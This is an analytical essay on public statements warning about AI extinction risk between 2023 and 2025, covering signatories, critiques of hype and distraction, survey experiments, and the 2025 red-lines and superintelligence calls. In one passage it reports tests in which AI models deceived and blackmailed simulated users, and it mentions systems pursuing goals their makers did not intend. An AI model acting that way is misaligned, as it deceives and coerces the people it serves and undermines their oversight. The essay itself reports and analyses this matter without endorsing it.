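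The 22-word statement left some room for interpretation. The security researcher Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid less attention to the word "extinction". Both he and Vardi were still listed as signatories in October 2024, although Vardi had told the MIT students that he saw no imminent doomsday. Vardi's position is consistent, since a danger can deserve attention long before it arrives, but his signature did not mean that he thought extinction was close.

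We also can't tell from the sentence how likely the signatories thought extinction was. A 1 percent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, so someone who is 99 percent confident that humanity will survive AI could sign sincerely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than that, but he signed the same sentence as people who may have been near or below the median.

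A signature also stays the same, and can remain accurate, when the signatory's opinion changes. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who signed the 2023 statement, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

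The statement also doesn't show what its signatories would give up to reduce the risk. One might accept a ten-year halt to AI development, while another might accept only a few more research grants. This has made the statement useful to people with demands of their own. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* cites it, with Altman's name, directly beneath a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. By signing, Altman and the others agreed that the risk was a priority, but not that superintelligence should be prohibited.

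### Were the companies advertising?

Kapoor and Narayanan had accused the pause letter of hype that helped companies sell AI, and the charge applied more strongly to the May statement because the companies' own leaders signed it. Fortune argued that the statement's lack of detail was probably a large part of its appeal to people like Altman, since the statement exaggerated the power of AI without limiting what the companies could do next. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reported a similar complaint, that industry leaders wanted to sound both all-powerful and responsible while they kept pushing a harmful technology.

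A second version of the charge is that strict regulation can favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and shut out small competitors. Altman had told senators that AI needed government intervention and supported a licence requirement for makers of the most advanced models. A Telegraph column quoted in the forum thread made this argument within a week of the launch, and another commenter there reported that suspicion of this kind was the most common objection on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

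The usual reply is that most of the signatories had nothing to sell, and the list largely supports this. Roughly one in six of the people on the Center for AI Safety's list on 31 May worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including a few professors with a second job at one of them. Others ran or advised smaller AI firms, but academics easily outnumbered company staff. Hinton had just left his job at Google, so he was unlikely to be promoting its products. A commenter in the forum thread suggested that the professors signed because warning about a distant catastrophe requires no sacrifice from them and draws attention away from present harms to which their own research contributes. That is possible but would be hard to show, and it can't explain why a philosopher or a physicist would sign.

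The two versions of the charge are also hard to reconcile. According to one, the leaders liked the sentence because it committed them to nothing, while according to the other, they wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. But the sentence doesn't call for regulation. Altman argued for licences elsewhere, and at most the statement helped make lawmakers more willing to listen to him.

It is also unclear whether the statement attracted money, if that was its aim. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused any of the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The explanation is still a good one, because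 ChatGPT had so many users that investors would have noticed it without a nonprofit's statement.

John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin to manage the technology. His interviewer also asked whether AI developers who warned about their own work were any different from the veterans of the atomic bomb project who founded the magazine in 1945. The comparison is limited because those physicists did not run companies competing to build the bomb. But a self-interested person's warning can still be correct, and the executives' interests don't explain why a retired professor signed.

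The executives' signatures should therefore count for less as a measure of concern, but most of the academics' signatures need no such adjustment. Without any employees of the three companies, the list would still have more than 300 names.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The other main criticism, also made of the pause letter, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. This criticism applies even to warnings from people with no commercial interest. In a tweet quoted by CJR, Emily Bender, one of the pause letter's sternest critics, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices. *Nature* made the argument more politely in an editorial that summer. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial as calling fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive".

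The organisers had expected this. In the press release, Hendrycks argued that society must address the harms people were already suffering and could prepare for worse ones at the same time. Fortune asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had more reason than most to worry about competition for attention, why he had signed. He replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

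Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing, as a control. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

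Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than others did.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The figures in brackets are p-values, corrected because the researchers tested many hypotheses. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

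| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
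| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and most of the estimates show a slight increase. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened, which is somewhat surprising because existential harms include extinction.

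One result does support the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected p-value just above the usual significance threshold. The effect disappeared in the larger third study. Judging from its uncorrected p-value of 0.45, that study's data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But half the participants in the second study were British and all those in the third were American, so the third study could have missed a real effect among British participants. The paper's title, which includes the claim that these narratives "do not distract", is a bit stronger than its results. The conclusion in its discussion section, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, is more careful.

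Participants in the experiments also read only five headlines and answered questions straight away, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably heard that AI might destroy humanity, which would make any further effect harder to find. Still, these experiments give little support to the distraction argument's fairly simple prediction about individuals. Events since then also fit the results. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) observed that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

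Survey participants can give every danger the highest rating, but governments and funders have to divide limited time and money among them. A legislature meets for a limited number of days, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing an AI catastrophe can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software. Institutions could therefore neglect present harms even if voters cared about them as much as before.

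The question of existential risk from AI reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

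Alarm about extinction may have taken time and money away from work on present harms. Or it may have increased the total by persuading governments to hire people who understood AI and could work on both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which happened. Finding out would require records of what legislators discussed in hearings, what funders gave grants for and what regulators' staff worked on, before and after May 2023.

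## Narrower letters and claims of fading concern, June 2023 to September 2025

After the extinction statement of May 2023, no warning devoted to AI attracted tens of thousands of signatures until October 2025. Scientists, politicians and company employees kept publishing joint statements, but these came from smaller or more specialised groups, and a few were replies to the earlier warnings.

| Statement | Published | Main request | Signatories | Count |
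|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Computer Society letter | 18 July 2023 | Professional standards and well-funded regulation | Technologists, executives, academics | Over 1,370 at launch |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023, March and September 2024, July 2025 | Global coordination and agreed limits | Invited scientists from China and the West | 19 names for the first |
| Mozilla statement | October 2023 | Open access to AI models | Researchers, engineers, activists | 1,821 by December 2025 |
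| The Elders' letter | 15 February 2024 | Long-term leadership on four global threats | Public figures, then anyone | Over 130 at launch, 2,672 by 2026 |
| Right to Warn | 4 June 2024 | Freedom for staff to speak about risks | Current and former AI company staff | 13 |
| Staff statement on SB 1047 | 9 September 2024 | A state safety law | Current and former AI company staff | 113 to 120 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 22 September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Vetted public figures and organisations | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch |

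Most of the organisers weren't trying to collect signatures from the general public, so these totals, though far below the pause letter's 31,810, mainly reflect whom the organisers wanted to sign.

### Replies to the alarm

BCS, the professional body for computing formerly called the British Computer Society, began inviting signatures for a counter-letter on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. BCS published the letter on 18 July, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,370 signatories. They said AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would do good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards for AI work, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation".

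The BCS letter gathered more than three times as many signatories in six weeks as the extinction statement had the day after launch. That doesn't mean experts leaned towards reassurance, because BCS counted everyone who signed, the Center for AI Safety had been selective, and a professional body has an obvious audience for such an appeal. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" in an ending with evil robots, but 1,370 people who chose to sign can't show what the whole community believes.

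The two sides also agreed on more than the headlines suggested. BCS opposed a pause, arguing that some countries would ignore it and bad actors would gain an advantage, but it wanted licensed professionals to build AI and supported regulation of how people use it. Someone quite worried about AI could sign the BCS letter, as long as they didn't fear that AI would cause human extinction.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* around the time of Britain's AI safety summit. The statement said that openness "needs to be a global priority", apparently echoing the wording of the extinction statement. Its signatories accepted that criminals and careless developers could misuse openly available models. But they thought it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight company control of the most capable models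 could protect society. They argued that outside researchers would find a model's faults sooner if they could inspect it.

The Mozilla list included well-known sceptics of catastrophe, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who had attacked the pause letter. But it also included Bruce Schneier, who had signed the extinction statement five months earlier, and the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, who both later backed the call for red lines. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract Mozilla's 1,821 signatures from the number of people who were worried, because the statement mostly measures opinion about open models.

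The Future of Life Institute and the youth campaign Encode Justice published another letter in October 2023. It asked for three US policies, including a licensing scheme, and covered present harms as well as future threats, perhaps in response to critics of the pause letter. The institute has since closed the signature list and does not show how many people signed.

### Former leaders and invited scientists

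The institute next partnered with the Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, and they released a joint letter on 15 February 2024 (The Elders, 2024). Duncan (2024), in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, counted more than 130 political figures, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors among the signatories at the launch, including the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. The public could also sign, and the counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* later reached 2,672.

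This letter came closest to repeating the pause letter in these two years, because the same institute collected signatures through the same kind of web form. It got about a twelfth as many signatures, which could fairly be cited as evidence of fading concern. But AI was only one of four threats in the letter, alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the signatories admitted that "we do not yet know how significant" its risks would be. They asked governments to finance clean energy, restart arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and begin building global governance for AI, so people whose main fear was AI had little reason to choose this letter.

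The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closed meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West agree on a statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started them with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The first took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, credits 19 people with the meeting's statement. The statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, calls for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance".

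The requests became more specific with each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists recommended red lines, things no AI system should ever do or be able to do. In Venice that September, they worked on enforcement. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers should have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could set common standards over time, and countries could bar developers who broke those standards from their markets. The scientists met again in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 to discuss AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, according to a summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

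A meeting has a limited number of places, so its list of signatories can't grow much when people become more alarmed. The dialogues still show that a core group stayed worried. Yao signed at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton signed in Beijing and Venice, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The dialogues also show that the concern wasn't only Western. That had been less clear from the extinction statement, which received mostly American and British publicity.

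### Employees who signed

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". Their main argument was that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they are required to disclose, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said that until governments can supervise these companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. Whistleblower laws offer little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

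They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no withholding of money already earned from people who criticise;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

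Former OpenAI employees have said that when they left, the company threatened to take away vested shares worth millions of dollars unless they gave up the right to criticise it.

By TIME's count, 11 of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Four still worked there, and all four signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only other current employee of either company, signed by name. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The pattern of anonymous signatures is consistent with that fear, although anonymity also suited the letter's argument.

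OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The letter followed a difficult few weeks for the company. According to VentureBeat, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, had just left, and the company had withdrawn a synthetic voice after a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had also formed a new safety committee and begun training its next major model.

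Thirteen people are too few to show much about opinion inside the companies, and their demands concerned the freedom to speak. An employee who found extinction far-fetched might still have signed out of anger at the confidentiality agreements. But the letter does show that several people with inside knowledge were worried enough to take a considerable risk, a year after the first wave of letters.

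Three months later, on 9 September 2024, a larger group of around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported California's SB 1047 in a joint statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety testing for the most powerful AI models and protected whistleblowers. The legislature had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. The employees believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms.

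Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signatories and cites the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 who worked for companies opposing the bill, about a third of the list. Those 37 are the most informative signatories because they publicly contradicted their employers while the bill awaited the governor's decision.

Signing was easier for the others. Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill (Brice 2024, Fortune), but it considered the bill good on balance, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Its co-founder Chris Olah could therefore sign without embarrassing the company. Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, also signed, and Musk had praised the bill. Former employees such as Leike and Hinton had already left the jobs they might have risked by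 signing.

The number of staff signatories rose almost ninefold between June and September 2024, but this doesn't mean that worry rose ninefold, because the letters differed. The June letter criticised the signatories' own companies over secrecy, while the September statement backed a bill that one major company viewed fairly favourably. A few people signed both, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. A comparison with the extinction statement is more useful. Company staff could sign that statement alongside their chief executives, so the 37 people who contradicted their employers in September gave stronger evidence of conviction.

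### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned the idea from the Beijing dialogue into a public campaign. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit) and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley ran it. Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a United Nations meeting in New York. The call urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

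The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons, on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. But the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. As with the extinction statement, leaving out the details lets people with different worries sign, whether they fear mass unemployment or losing control of AI. The request is much firmer, because it specifies who should act, what they should produce and by when.

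At launch, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) claimed the support of more than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, among them the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. By July 2026 there were more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. The signing form invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and the organisers review each entry before publishing it. The growth over those ten months therefore depended partly on whom the organisers approached and accepted.

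The campaign added new groups to a core of scientists who had been signing since 2023. The organisers described the list as the sign of "a new phase of global concern, expanding beyond the AI scientific community", which is only partly right. Three Nobel laureates in economics were new, as was Jennifer Doudna, who shared the chemistry prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But the former presidents Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos belong to the Elders, which had warned about ungoverned AI 19 months earlier, and the extinction statement had already attracted people from outside the field. At least eight of the 19 people credited with the Ditchley statement also signed, including Bengio, Russell and Yao.

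Signatories from frontier AI companies included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind researcher Ian Goodfellow and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese company Z.ai signed as an organisation. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, are not among the names the organisers display. They may have objected to binding limits, or the organisers may not have asked them.

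Recruiting 200 public figures takes time, so the organisers had presumably been at work for months before September. Nobel laureates, former presidents and senior company scientists were therefore willing to sign a strong demand in mid-2025, when several commentators thought the alarm was over.

### Had the worried lost, or had people stopped worrying?

In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) observed that the people building AI were still warning that it could wipe out humanity, and that "most people ignore or dismiss" the idea. Three months later Axios was blunter. In the week in May when Sutskever left OpenAI and the company demonstrated a chatty voice assistant, it published Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight*. ("Doomer" is a common and usually mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

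Axios claimed that people who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible were now "calling the shots" in the industry, and it had good evidence. OpenAI had lost its last influential leader known to question Altman's haste, its competitors had adopted the same approach, and Musk was putting billions into his own AI company. Axios also claimed that predictions of doom "looked increasingly far-fetched" as people got used to the limits and frustrations of the AI tools they had, but it offered no survey or other measurement to support this. It noted that dangers such as discrimination and misinformation had grown while companies sidelined the ethicists who had warned about them, so by its own account people can lose influence when their worries are becoming more justified.

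At the end of 2024, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, reviewed the year in *Techdirt*. She wrote that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down". Her evidence was almost entirely political. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU's AI Act, had come to think that it perhaps set the regulatory bar too high. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less inclined to listen to warnings of doom. But in the same article she counted hundreds of organisations working on existential risk from AI, which she estimated had $1.6 billion in funding, and described a proposal for a 20-year pause in place of the six-month one, so it is hard to describe the movement as discouraged. One reader replied to her summary, "If anything, it's higher than it was."

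The veto is the clearest case of a political defeat that reveals little about concern. Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it. The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition, while unions and more than 180 artists backed the bill. On the other side, over 140 technology companies signed a letter against the bill by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, and a separate open letter asked Newsom for the veto. The Future of Life Institute (2024) said the bill had overwhelming public support and blamed its defeat on "intense pushback from Big Tech". The institute had supported the bill, so its description of public opinion deserves some caution. Newsom was choosing between two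 organised camps, and his choice doesn't show whether either had shrunk.

A better argument for fading concern appeared after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan described a move from existential fear to ordinary worries about work. He thought this was largely due to an emerging consensus that GPT-5 "wasn't all that great", though he found the model amazing himself. He also pointed out that developers had trained models beyond the computing thresholds lawmakers once treated as dangerous, without the disasters some people had feared. This argument is about what people believe, and it gives them a sensible reason to worry less. But Krishnan had long rejected the idea of an existential threat, and he named nobody who had changed their mind.

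In the same month, Matteo Wong reached a different conclusion in an Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). Wong agreed that "the panic settled" after 2023, and suggested that the shock of ChatGPT had worn off for the public because chatbots were still telling people to put glue on pizza in 2024. Company executives had moved on to warning about China. But Wong wrote that in 2025 the doomers "may be on the cusp of another resurgence".

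His first main reason was that AI had improved faster since late 2024 and that models had deceived and blackmailed simulated users in tests. His second was that the people sounding the alarm had become better at it. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a long and heavily footnoted scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, and Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wong thought open letters were easier to dismiss than long reports. If the campaigners agreed, the lack of mass letters in 2024 and early 2025 may partly reflect a switch to longer formats.

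Most of Wong's evidence about rising alarm comes from people who had devoted their careers to AI risk. Soares told him "We've run out of time", and Max Tegmark said that the world was two years away from something people could lose control over. These quotations show that the most committed had become more desperate, but not that anyone had joined them. Some of the news was also less alarming, since Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland told Wong that they now expected superintelligence somewhat later than they had when they published their scenario.

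Four months later, Garrison Lovely found that critics of the doomers still thought their own side was winning. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces his article for MIT Technology Review, reports that talk of an AI bubble and disappointment with GPT-5 had put the doomers "on the back foot". They nonetheless felt undeterred, and Lovely counted the calls for red lines among their successes.

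Writers on both sides agree that those who warned of catastrophe lost influence in industry and government during 2024. Wong and Axios also agree that the general public was less interested in the subject than in 2023, though neither measured public interest. The evidence that concern declined is much weaker for scientists and company employees, who continued to issue statements throughout.

### Model releases and the letters that followed

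If new capabilities were enough to cause alarm, letters should have followed the big model releases. The pause letter came about two weeks after GPT-4. The table shows whether a mass warning followed the best-known later releases. A mass warning here means a statement mainly about the dangers of AI that anyone could sign and thousands of people did.

| Model | Developer | Released | Mass warning within two months | Narrower warning within two months |
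|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Pause letter | – |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | None | – |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 6 December 2023 | None | – |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | None | Beijing dialogue |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | None | Right to Warn |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 23 July 2024 | None | SB 1047 staff statement, Venice dialogue |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | None | Venice dialogue (same month) |
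| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | None | – |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | None | – |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | None | Shanghai dialogue |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | None | Global Call for AI Red Lines |

None of the 11 releases after GPT-4 drew a mass warning within two months. That limit is rather strict, though, and excludes two statements by about two weeks each: the extinction statement, which came 77 days after GPT-4, and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which came 76 days after GPT-5.

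Six of the eight narrower warnings published between October 2023 and September 2025 came within two months of a model release on this list, but chance alone would put five or six there. Companies released models so often that about two-thirds of the days between June 2023 and the red lines call fall within two months of a listed release.

The political calendar explains the letters' dates better than model releases do. BCS and Mozilla both addressed the debate around Britain's safety summit. The Elders wrote for a year in which half the world's adults faced elections and the United Nations had a summit in September. Company employees supported SB 1047 when it reached the governor's desk, three days before OpenAI announced o1-preview. The red lines campaign opened during the UN General Assembly. Right to Warn came three weeks after GPT-4o, but it was about the treatment of employees, and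 the departures from OpenAI's safety team are a more likely trigger than the model's release.

Silence after a release can mean that people have become used to new models. Such habituation would support the claim that concern is fading, and Axios described something like it in May 2024. Demonstrating it would require a release that experts found alarming and the public ignored.

The best candidate is o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which made them much better at science, mathematics and programming. Two years later, Wong (2026), in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, dated the start of a crisis to the day OpenAI announced the model and wrote that the crisis "began quietly". But few people outside the field could have seen the model's significance at the time, so the silence may show only that they hadn't understood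 it.

People may also stay calm because a release is unimpressive. GPT-5 was the most eagerly awaited model of the period, but Wong found that it couldn't reliably count the letter B in "blueberry" or do basic arithmetic, although it could apparently do new mathematics. A few hours before the launch, even a writer who takes the dangers seriously titled an issue of a long-running newsletter *AI 128 four hours until probably not the apocalypse*. If people are quiet because a model is disappointing, their silence is a sensible response to the evidence, and they may be just as ready as before to be alarmed by the next large advance.

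Organisers may have been busy with other work. In September 2024 the American groups most likely to organise a letter about o1-preview were trying to save SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed the bill, the Center for AI Policy's press release *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* cited the new model as a reason to regret the veto, since OpenAI had not ruled out that o1-preview could cause catastrophic harm. A count of open letters would miss that expression of alarm. Something similar probably happened in the summer of 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky had a book coming out and the organisers of the red lines call were recruiting Nobel laureates.

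## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the call for red lines, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in".

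Because both conditions have to hold, the public could keep the ban in force even after every scientist was satisfied, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear for their jobs. The scientific condition is hard to meet because researchers would have to agree that a system will be safe before anyone has built it, since the ban forbids building one to find out. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority makes a consensus, how to measure public support, which countries' citizens count or who should impose the ban.

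A preamble lists the worries behind the demand, including "human economic obsolescence", lost freedoms, national security risks and possible extinction. The organisers said they aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety had also used the phrase "common knowledge" to describe the aim of its extinction statement.

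### A stronger demand that costs less to sign

The October 2025 statement called for a ban with no end date. On paper, this is far stronger than the pause letter, which called for a six-month pause, or the extinction statement, which called for no specific action. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, placed the new demand somewhere between the two. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

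People could read the 2025 call for a prohibition as mild because superintelligence didn't exist. A laboratory head who took the pause letter seriously in March 2023 would have had to cancel a training run that spring. The same person could sign the 2025 statement and start training a new model the next day, as long as that model was unlikely to be a superintelligence.

How much someone gives up by signing therefore depends on how soon they expect superintelligence. A sceptic who thinks it is a century away gives up nothing. thezvi pointed out that the statement's most vocal critics did not expect it within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. Those who expect to build it soon have the most to lose. Sam Altman had said in September that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to AFP's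 *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

The strength of the demand is therefore a poor guide to concern. Someone equally worried in 2023 and 2025 might have refused to support a six-month halt to real projects and then signed a call for an indefinite ban on hypothetical ones.

### A coalition by design

According to TIME, the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a broad range of signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the actor Stephen Fry also signed. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

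The organisers also said at the launch that five Nobel laureates had signed. That count was slightly too high, because it included Beatrice Fihn, who was not a laureate herself but led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the 2017 peace prize.

CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark told CBS News that the argument had previously "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now "gone very mainstream". The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that the breadth of the list showed "that opinions are changing", but the organisers had set out to recruit a broad list. There is no sign that anyone had asked Bannon or Moore to sign a letter in 2023, so we cannot tell whether they had changed their minds.

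The signatories also had quite different concerns. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes some of them. The institute's website now dates the announcement to March 2026, five months after the launch. Moore objected to machines "that nobody knows how to control". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI would "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, and wrote that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. His complaint was about products that already existed, which the ban would not cover.

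Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He said he empathised with them because competition made them feel they couldn't slow down. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

This makes the executives' absence easier to interpret than it was for the red lines call, whose organisers may never have approached them. Altman, for example, presumably received a letter and didn't sign. But that is weak evidence of how worried he was, since he has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company" and the statement called for a ban on its main goal. Peng Zhang, head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign.

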